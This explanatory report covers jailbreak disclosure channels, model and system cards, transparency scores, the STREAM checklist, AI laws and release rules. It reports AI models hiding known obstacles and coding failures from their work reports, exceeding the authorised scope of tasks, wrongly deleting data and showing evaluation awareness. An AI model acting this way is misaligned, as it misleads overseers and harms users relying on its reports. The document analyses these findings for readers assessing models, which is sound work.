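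Google is right that no company can quickly make a model immune to jailbreaks. But a company can block one reported technique much sooner. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic trained and tested a new classifier to do this in less than three weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence later. This gives companies a motive to ignore reports, but it doesn't show that any did so for that reason, because outsiders would see the same silence if nobody was checking the inbox.

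Anthropic has since opened a much less restrictive channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, run through HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay for reports, even though Anthropic has warned that researchers without well-paid legitimate channels may sell jailbreaks on the black market.

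Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to government pressure. The timing supports them, because Anthropic announced the new channel on the day the export controls ended. It also makes sense to treat the subjects differently, because software makers can repair a vulnerability after it becomes public, but nobody can withdraw published instructions for a biological weapon. This difference justifies keeping dangerous answers secret permanently, but not forbidding researchers to say that they found a jailbreak and when the company fixed it.

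In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and warn every affected company at the same time. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix its models. They cite CERT/CC as an example, a centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but the tool will work only if developers respond to the reports.

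The developers have made some progress. The Forum's scale could replace some of the hidden grading criteria for cybersecurity, but it doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons, and researchers would still need someone to send reports to. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had also set up a system for sharing information among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members don't include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 yielded the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test a month later.

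## What model cards record

Jailbreak reports go to developers and rarely reach customers, so a customer who wants to know how a model fails usually has to start with its model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for every released model in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They were reacting to failures discovered too late. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition software didn't detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, but companies were already using it and the documentation gave buyers little warning.

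### The nine parts of the 2019 card

| Part | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, any cut-offs, and the method for estimating uncertainty |
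| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least how the data are spread across groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice to users |

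Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down their results by group and condition because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a face detector misses 50 of 1,000 faces, or 5%. If 100 of the faces belong to older men and the detector misses 32 of those, it misses 18 of the other 900. Its miss rate is then 32% for older men and 2% for everyone else, a 16-fold difference.

Other industries had already made the mistake of not testing how their products affect women. Car makers introduced crash-test dummies with female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials with only male participants led to overdoses in women.

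Mitchell and colleagues also ask for results on combinations of characteristics, because results for one characteristic at a time can mislead. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost a lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Separate results for women and for Black people would have hidden the problem.

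When a developer expects a factor to matter but has no data on it, the card should still list the factor and explain why it is missing from the results. Without that entry, readers can't tell whether a condition is safe or just untested.

The paper includes two sample cards. One covers a program that detects smiles in photographs, and gives four error rates by age and gender with 95% confidence intervals. The false negative rate, the share of smiling people the program marks as not smiling, was higher for men than for women. The false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. A single accuracy figure would not have shown these differences. The card also lists as a limitation that the test did not cover race or skin type.

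The other sample card covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, and compares versions 1 and 5 on the same artificial sentences. Version 1 did badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 performed more evenly across the groups. Some users had noticed the fault in version 1. If the developers had made a breakdown like this for the first release, they might have found the fault before users did.

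### Why intended use comes before the numbers

The 2019 card for the smile detector states the intended uses before any results because an error rate that is harmless in one job can be unacceptable in another. Those uses include cartoon effects and finding smiling photos. The card rules out detecting emotions, since the people who labelled the photographs judged only how faces looked. A photo album that wrongly picks out a few older men does little damage. An employer who used the program to rate his staff's mood would be relying on an ability that nobody had tested, since even a perfect score on the card would show only that the program could recognise smiling faces.

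The intended use also determines which errors matter most. People who run a surveillance system want it to miss few targets, while the people under surveillance worry more about false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized.

Model cards list out-of-scope uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes these as uses closely related to the intended ones or easily confused with them. A good warning is specific. For instance, the card for a text classifier might rule out passages shorter than 100 tokens.

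Warnings about general-purpose models often cover tasks the model could do too well. OpenAI restricts what GPT-6.2 Astra will do in cybersecurity for this reason, whereas the smile detector's card rules out emotion detection because the program would do it badly. A customer who ignores the smile detector's warning gets poor results, but one who gets round OpenAI's restriction could harm other people. A card should therefore make clear whether it excludes a use because the model is unreliable or because it is dangerous.

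### Short cards and system cards

Developers who let anyone download their models mostly write short cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of these cards. In the sections on use, developers named specific tasks, such as "generating tweets related to Indian politics". About a quarter of the completed sections included guidelines for operating the model.

Developers of the most capable commercial models write system cards instead. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, according to the news site NCT. OpenAI calls its GPT-5.6 system card a detailed report of its work "to understand and mitigate" the model's safety risks before deployment. Such documents are more records of a safety investigation than guides to choosing a model. OpenAI still uses the older name for some narrow tools. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a "model card" for a classifier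 that detects images of child sexual abuse, among system cards for its larger products.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It differs from a typical short card in all three of the things a customer is likely to look up first:

| | Short card for a downloadable model | GPT-6.2 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on named datasets, for example for accuracy in classification or translation | Tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, which OpenAI compares with its capability thresholds |
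| Limits | Known weaknesses and disclaimers, such as "not intended for production" | Changes since GPT-6 Astra, including lower resistance to jailbreaks before OpenAI adjusted the models |
| Intended use | Often one task | Rules on who may use which abilities |

The rules in the last row are detailed. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of separately approved customers access to a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Approval covers one field and one use, and OpenAI continues to monitor these customers. A developer who lets people download a model can write similar rules into the licence but has no comparable way to monitor how they use it.

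A system card may not include a plain statement of what the model is for. None of the first ten chapter titles in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card is about intended use, although whole chapters cover health, hallucinations and monitoring the model's reasoning. Someone choosing a model to sort customer emails may learn more from a one-page card if its author tested the model on that task.

Model cards also vary in length, but even a long card can leave out basic facts. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" beside Anthropic's enormous ones. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card contains "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test and doesn't even give the number of questions. Without that number, a reader can't tell how much of a difference between two models could be due to chance.

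Another proposal is to organise the card by hazard. Each known danger would have its own entry and identifier, as software flaws do in security databases, and the developer would update the entry after every fix. The appliance shop's card might have an entry for dangerous advice about hot appliances, which would record the burning heater, the new classifier and the customers it wrongly flagged. A machine-readable card would store these facts in fixed fields, so that software could compare models or alert customers to changes. It is difficult to agree on what goes into each field, but without agreement the comparisons can mislead, since two jailbreak success rates aren't comparable if they come from different attacks and judges.

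### How a card makes behaviour measurable

Words such as "honest" or "careful" are too vague to track from one model to the next. To measure a behaviour, a developer has to define it and choose a test as a proxy for it. The developer then has to report the result on the card, with its uncertainty and an earlier model's result for comparison, and run the same test on the next version.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reported how often its models went beyond the authorised scope of a task. OpenAI built a new test for this after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The test gives models difficult or impossible tasks, which might lead them to overstep. In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

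A reader also needs the number of cases to judge the zero. A rate of 48% could be 12 out of 25 or 240 out of 500. No failures in 25 cases would be compatible with a true rate as high as 11%, while no failures in 500 would put the upper bound at 0.6%. Astra would be clearly better than Sol on this test either way, but the difference would matter to a company planning to run thousands of difficult tasks. OpenAI says it tested Sol without production safeguards. The comparison is fair only if Astra was also tested without them, since the safeguards could otherwise account for some of the improvement.

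### Omitted obstacles in GPT-6.2 Astra

In the overview of the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI writes that both new models were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by Mowshowitz). For example, a programmer might ask a model to repair some software. If the model sees that one test keeps failing but reports only the repairs that worked, the programmer will probably think the job is finished, even if every sentence in the report is true.

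The card covers this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a headline from The New Stack, a technology news site, that OpenAI's own tests showed GPT-6.2 Astra to be "twice as likely to hide coding failures". Owen notes that the headline doesn't identify the model used for comparison. OpenAI's overview does, if the headline refers to the same result.

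| Link | In OpenAI's overview sentence | Needed to check the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Leaving known obstacles out of a report | A rule for deciding what the model knew and what it should have mentioned |
| Test | Not named | The tasks, their number and the judge, from the section on the test |
| Result | "More likely" | The rate for each model |
| Uncertainty | None | An interval, or the counts behind each rate |
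| Baseline | GPT-6 Astra | Confirmation that both models had the same tasks, tools and safeguards |

"Twice as likely" is more informative than "more likely", but it doesn't give the rate, which could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%. A customer might accept the first increase but refuse to leave the model unsupervised after the second. The ratio also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. If GPT-6 Astra hid an obstacle in 5 of 500 tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra in 10 of 500, two models that hide obstacles equally often would show a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. If the counts were 50 and 100, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

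In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI lists two tests under the heading of deceptive interactions with users, "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". It lists no test called "Blocker Deception". If OpenAI introduced that test for GPT-6.2, readers can't find the baseline score for GPT-6 Astra in the older card. The comparison between the two models would still be sound if OpenAI also ran the new test on GPT-6 Astra, which is a common way to set a baseline.

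Part of the increase in omissions may be due to shorter reports. OpenAI's guide for developers describes GPT-6.2 Astra as "more concise and direct by default than earlier models", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, and shorter reports tend to leave out more of everything, including bad news. Neither OpenAI's overview nor the guide makes this connection. Testers could check it by asking both models for a full list of unresolved problems. If the gap disappeared, a developer could largely fix the problem with a better instruction. If the new model still left out more, brevity would not explain the gap, and the case for calling the behaviour deception would be stronger.

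Mowshowitz draws a gloomier conclusion from the rest of OpenAI's sentence. He expects test results to become more misleading as models become more capable, so he thinks similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. His argument has some force for GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI also found that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness. But greater awareness doesn't establish whether the scores are too high or too low, and testing still detected the increase in omitted obstacles.

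### Why scores from successive cards may not match

A behaviour is hard to track across models when the test changes. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI measured how often models presented partial answers as complete, using requests that resembled real traffic. Mowshowitz reports a large improvement on that measure. Presenting a partial answer as complete is similar to omitting an obstacle, but the result can't be combined with the one for GPT-6.2 to show that honesty improved and then got worse, because the tasks and the definition of failure probably differ, and the judge's errors might too. OpenAI suspected that some changes in the GPT-5.5 results came from false alarms that affected one model more than another.

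A developer who replaces a test can run the old and new versions on both models. This takes more testing, but it shows how much of a change in results comes from the test. Mitchell and colleagues' toxicity card is easy to read because both versions of the classifier were tested on the same sentences. Mowshowitz would go further by having every leading company run every other company's tests, which would also let customers compare models from different developers. Companies would first have to share the tests, which would then become less useful sooner, as any public list does.

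Test conditions can change even when the test's name stays the same. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI had quietly raised some of GPT-6 Astra's scores around its launch. Reuel and Hardy told Fortune that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, which helps its marketing. A score achieved with more thinking time or better tools can be legitimate, because customers may use the model that way, but it becomes misleading if the card compares it with an older model's score under worse conditions.

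Saturated tests, which models already pass almost every time, can't show further improvement. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's tests for harmful responses to images are still saturated in the GPT-5.5 card. Such tests are still worth keeping because they can show that a new model has become much worse. But two near-perfect scores are weak evidence that two models are equally safe, because a harder test might show a difference.

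Summary claims are hard to check without a stated threshold. In its launch announcement, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model", with "substantial improvements" in understanding what users want. To check this, a reader would need to know how large an improvement OpenAI counts as substantial and how it weighs a gain on one test against a loss on another. OpenAI does acknowledge, in the safety overview of the model's system card, that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

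A relative improvement doesn't show how often a model still fails. Mowshowitz reports that incidents in which a model wrongly deleted data fell by about two thirds between OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.5. Users can now recover the data about half the time. This is good progress, and repeating the test made it visible. But a customer deciding whether to let a model delete files needs the remaining rate, which could still be too high.

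The product that customers use may also differ from the model in the card. GPT-5.5-Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power, and OpenAI tested it separately only where it thought the difference mattered. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the GPT-6.2 models refuse after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks fall, so scores from before and after the change measure different behaviour. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour in all external use where the model operates tools, but a laboratory test of the model alone doesn't include that protection.

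Developers who build on a model change it further. Search Engine Journal reports that, since GPT-6.2, OpenAI's service discards the model's earlier reasoning when an application edits the previous conversation. A test of one uninterrupted conversation might therefore be a poor predictor of how the model behaves in an application that routinely shortens old messages. The guide also advises developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise", because the new model already writes more briefly. An instruction that was harmless with GPT-6 Astra might lead GPT-6.2 Astra to leave out something important.

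A company may also update a product without writing a complete new card. OpenAI often publishes an addendum instead, as it did when it added GPT-6.1 Terra to the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2's safeguards as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards, so readers need all three documents for the full account. This practice avoids repetition but makes it harder to tell which old results still apply.

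In May 2025, OpenAI opened a website for safety results that it would update between releases. It explained that "system cards describe safety metrics at launch", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The cards can also change. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had softened a passage about AI self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card on launch day. The change logs OpenAI keeps for its recent cards are therefore worth reading.

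### What a buyer can take from a card

Suppose the appliance shop considers using GPT-6.2 Astra to process refunds overnight and report to the staff each morning. The card gives the shop good reason to worry that the model will leave failed refunds out of its report. If the payment service rejects three of 40 refunds, the model might report only the 37 that went through. The shop should check for this even if it doesn't know exactly how often it happened in OpenAI's tests. Ordinary code can compare the morning report with the payment records and list every refund missing from the report.

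Owen similarly advises programmers to check a model's report that a job is done by running the tests themselves and reading the changes before accepting them. This is sensible with any model, but the finding in the card helps a developer decide where to focus these checks.

The card can also help the shop eliminate a model. Further testing has little point if the developer rules out the shop's intended use or restricts an ability the shop needs. If the developer ran two models through the same test under the same conditions, the card can show which is more likely to have a particular weakness.

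The shop can't get a failure rate for its own assistant from OpenAI's results, because OpenAI tested programming tasks rather than refund requests and didn't use the shop's instructions, tools or customer records. If GPT-6.2 Astra left obstacles out of its reports in 4% of OpenAI's tasks, the rate in the shop could be lower because the work is simpler, or higher because the shop's instructions ask for a two-line report. The shop would have to run its own test, for instance by making the payment service reject some trial refunds and counting how many reports mention the rejection.

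A buyer also cannot tell from the card alone whether its author left out unwelcome results. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended outside audits and adversarial testing as well. For the shop, this means giving more weight to findings that someone outside the company has reproduced, and asking the supplier for the number of tasks, the judge and the test conditions behind any figure that would affect its decision.

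## How complete the cards are and what the law requires

A buyer reading a single model card can't easily tell what its author left out, but researchers can at least count the missing subjects by comparing many cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) did this for 32,111 cards. According to *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), it found that quality varied widely and that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

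### What the cards leave out

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared ten model cards with what ethicists and officials think cards should contain. They compiled 43 requirements, largely from 26 guidelines on ethics and AI, and checked which ones each card met. All ten cards explained the quality of the data, the training or the results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, and one gave details of an audit. None described protections against outside attackers or safeguards for the privacy of people in the data.

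Ten cards is a small sample, but it probably isn't unfair to developers, because earlier studies had praised five of them. A card gets credit for a requirement if it covers the subject at all, so cards that cover more of the required subjects score higher.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models. A search program collected documents about each model, including blog posts, and three language models decided by majority vote whether each subject was detailed, mentioned or absent. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Several leading developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%.

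Safety evaluation accounts for 25 of the scale's 100 points, and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks account for 20. But publishing red-teaming results is worth only one point, compared with four for describing the model's architecture. Jailbreaks are a separate entry, also worth four.

Deception is worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points, or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations and 58% for child safety. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because the sample includes vision models, and a section on deception makes little sense for a model that only labels pictures.

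A completeness score also rewards developers for filling a field with anything plausible. Zhang and colleagues had language models write cards from research papers and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. A developer who uses software to fill in every field could therefore get a higher score with a less accurate card.

### Grades for companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December, is the latest edition. Thirty-four of its indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

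The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two years aren't directly comparable. The researchers had since added four companies, rewritten the indicators and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges, made several stricter. The new companies can't explain the whole fall, because Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Stricter indicators could explain part of those losses, since a company could publish exactly what it had published before and still score lower. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

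Scores on the index also reflect how much effort companies put into taking part. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than the six, including Anthropic, whose information the researchers had to collect themselves.

Most companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

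The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they publish. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, and decided for themselves how much each of the 37 indicators should count. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

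Some of the indicators have little to do with whether a model is safe to use. A company can improve its grade by answering the institute's own survey or by endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Other indicators cover military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. These are reasonable things to ask about a company, but they make the grade a poor guide to any particular model. The institute concedes it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

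The three scales disagree most about xAI:

| Company | *AI Transparency Atlas*, 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 | *AI Safety Index*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | About 80% | 14 of 100 | F |
| Anthropic | About 80% | In a middle group that averages 36 | C+ |
| Meta | About 80% | In the same middle group | D+ |

xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous knowledge, which earn many points in the Atlas. The transparency index asks much more about data, computing power and use after release. The institute's experts faulted xAI because nothing in its procedures links a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

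None of the three scores shows that a model is safer. A developer could earn full marks in the Atlas by reporting poor results in detail. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) makes the same point about the transparency index, noting that a system can perform well with little documentation or poorly with a lot. xAI scored high in the Atlas for an earlier model, but its later Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's attacks.

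### Late, missing and thin cards

Surveys score only the documents that exist, but in spring 2025 two leading developers released models without a card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a first, short card weeks later. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the fuller report, which is dated 27 June, three months after the model became available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that the model wasn't at the frontier.

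OpenAI's explanation had some merit, since a weaker model is less likely to have new dangerous abilities. But a card also covers how often a model makes things up or follows planted instructions, which customers need to know about any model they use. A card published late is of little help to customers who have already built a product on the model.

Both companies now publish more. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 card on launch day. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) reports that Google split the material for Gemini 3 Pro into a short model card, a longer report under its Frontier Safety Framework and a supplement on methods. The short card states that the model reached none of Google's critical capability levels. Readers have to open the longer report to learn what those levels are and how Google tested for them.

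Samadi thinks such a set of documents can be clearer than one enormous report if readers can find their way through it. The danger is that the short card circulates without the others. His other extreme is Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, which has scorecards, confidence intervals, appendices and a change log. Unlike many cards, it separates the risk before safeguards from the risk remaining after them. But Samadi warns that so much material can make readers confident before they have understood its limits.

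### What a card should state about a test

A reader can judge a test result only if the card describes the test. Medicine faced the same problem with drug trials and adopted CONSORT, a checklist of what a published trial must report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a similar checklist for AI. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological abilities and has 28 criteria in six groups:

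| Group | What the reader should learn |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which danger the test is about, what score would confirm it or rule it out, and what a typical question looks like |
| Construction and grading | How many questions there are, who wrote the marking criteria, and how well the graders agree |
| Elicitation | Which version the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard the testers tried |
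| Performance | The score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | How human experts did, who they were, or why no human comparison was possible |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how long it had to study the results before release |

Each criterion has a minimum for partial credit and a longer list of requirements for full credit. Some details could help an attacker, so a developer may leave them out of the public card if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's confirmation.

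STREAM rates how well developers report a test, not the test itself, so a perfect description of a useless test can satisfy every applicable criterion. Readers could at least see that the test was useless, which is often impossible now.

Reed and two colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had all helped write the checklist, so they knew what each criterion meant but weren't neutral about its value. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment. For each report's best-reported test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

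Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what result would overturn the developer's conclusion.

Sample questions matter most when a test is private. Anthropic's report described a set of 33 questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Readers can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan something difficult. One example with the dangerous details removed would have shown which, without spoiling the test.

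### One biology result under STREAM

In the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the research group SecureBio, a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. In its o3 report, OpenAI gave a score of 59% for both o3 and the earlier model o1, which suggests that o3 was no better at this work.

| STREAM asks for | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| The type of question | Multiple choice, with one answer to select |
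| The effect of any departure from the standard method | No explanation |
| Human scores for comparison | Given |
| A measure of uncertainty | No confidence interval |
| A sample question | None |
| Full details of elicitation | Not given |
| A result that would have changed the conclusion | Not stated |

The second row mattered most. SecureBio recommends asking the model to find every correct answer, which is much harder than picking one. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden this improvement, because it gives a model that recognises one correct answer the same credit as a model that recognises them all.

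OpenAI couldn't have cited this method, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But OpenAI could have warned readers that an easier format might hide progress. In the same report, it explained how it had changed another biology test to make it harder.

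The missing interval also matters, because a nine-point gap on a test of 50 questions, for example, could easily be chance.

Human scores can also mislead if people and the model took a test in different formats. The Gemini report included no human scores, so Reed and colleagues added them from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison makes the model look better than it was.

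### European law

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what they found. They must show this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request and give a shorter version to companies that build on the model. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training data.

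The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and conduct and document adversarial testing. Red-teaming the largest models is therefore a legal duty in Europe, though the Act sets no minimum number of attacks or maximum success rate.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model before release. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They publish summaries only as far as this helps reduce the risks.

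The percentages in *AI Transparency Atlas* don't measure compliance with these rules, although Mamirov and colleagues use that word. They took their legal baseline from Annex IV of the Act, which covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, while other annexes cover general-purpose models.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including later adjustments, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework every year that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

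Developers must also publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially changed model. The report must state the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. A system card that contains all this counts as the report. The law therefore requires much of what a model card contains, but it does not specify how to test models.

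Under SB 53, a developer of a covered model can no longer publish its card weeks after the release. Weaker models are still exempt, but the exemption depends on how much computing power was used to train them, which is among the things companies disclose least. If a company said that a model like GPT-4.1 fell below the limit, its customers could not check.

| | EU AI Act, largest models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
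|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the developer documents | Tests, risks, safeguards and serious incidents | A yearly framework, a report on each model, and critical incidents | A safety framework and incidents |
| Who sees it | Mainly the AI Office | The public, except for incident reports, which go to the state | The public sees the framework, and the state receives incident reports |
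| Adversarial testing | Required | Not prescribed | Not prescribed |
| Who can check | The AI Office, which may test the model itself | The attorney general, with help from protected whistleblowers | A new state office and the attorney general |

Californian developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*. New York allows 72 hours. Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

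SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. The legislature weakened the bill after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The state may go further. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered stronger recommendations in September 2026, and that on 18 November California proposed safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. These are legislative proposals and are not yet binding.

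### Defensive writing

SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own safety frameworks but largely lets them decide what to promise in them. This gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible and to keep the wording general, because such promises are easier to keep.

The Future of Life Institute found a similar pattern in 2026. As legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published fuller frameworks, but all four also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if danger approached. The timing is consistent with the objection, but competition explains the weakened or dropped pledges at least as well, since some of the companies made their pledges depend on what their rivals do.

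Companies aren't reliably candid in voluntary cards either. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, a 2026 dataset of legal rules and cases). Wan, Klyman and colleagues attribute the gap between IBM's 95 points and xAI's 14 mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, and on several subjects they don't expect market forces to bring improvement.

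There is little evidence so far that legal rules produce better cards. Companies that signed the EU code score slightly higher on the transparency index, but mostly because they publish more about matters such as usage policies. Companies that already disclosed more may also have been more willing to sign.

Defensive writing obscures judgements more than facts. A lawyer can easily turn "we found a serious weakness" into "some residual risk remains", but can do little to obscure the number of questions, the version tested or the previous model's score. A law that required the facts on STREAM's list would therefore leave less room for evasion than one that asks for a summary. Developers could prepare for such a law with a completeness check like the one in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which shows which fields they have left empty.

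Confidential reports give developers less reason to be vague, since they can tell the AI Office about a weakness without telling customers or attackers. But then only the regulator's staff can spot a mistake. METR, for instance, needed non-public material to find the understatement in Anthropic's August risk report.

No reporting rule can stop a company from falsifying its results. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and researchers exposed it by measuring the exhaust on the road. McCaslin and colleagues cite the case as a reason for better reporting standards, but such standards would not have exposed the manipulation. The nearest equivalent to the road measurements in any of these laws is the AI Office's power to run its own tests on a model.

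## How findings decided releases

None of these laws sets a test score at which a developer must withhold a model, so developers mostly decide for themselves, under policies they wrote and can change. When a test goes badly, a developer can release the model anyway, add safeguards, restrict who gets the model, delay the release, shelve the model or, if people are already using it, withdraw it.

### The companies' own rules

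OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces better AI). Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also meet this standard during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

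OpenAI can therefore release a model that reaches a threshold, but only if it judges the safeguards good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight.

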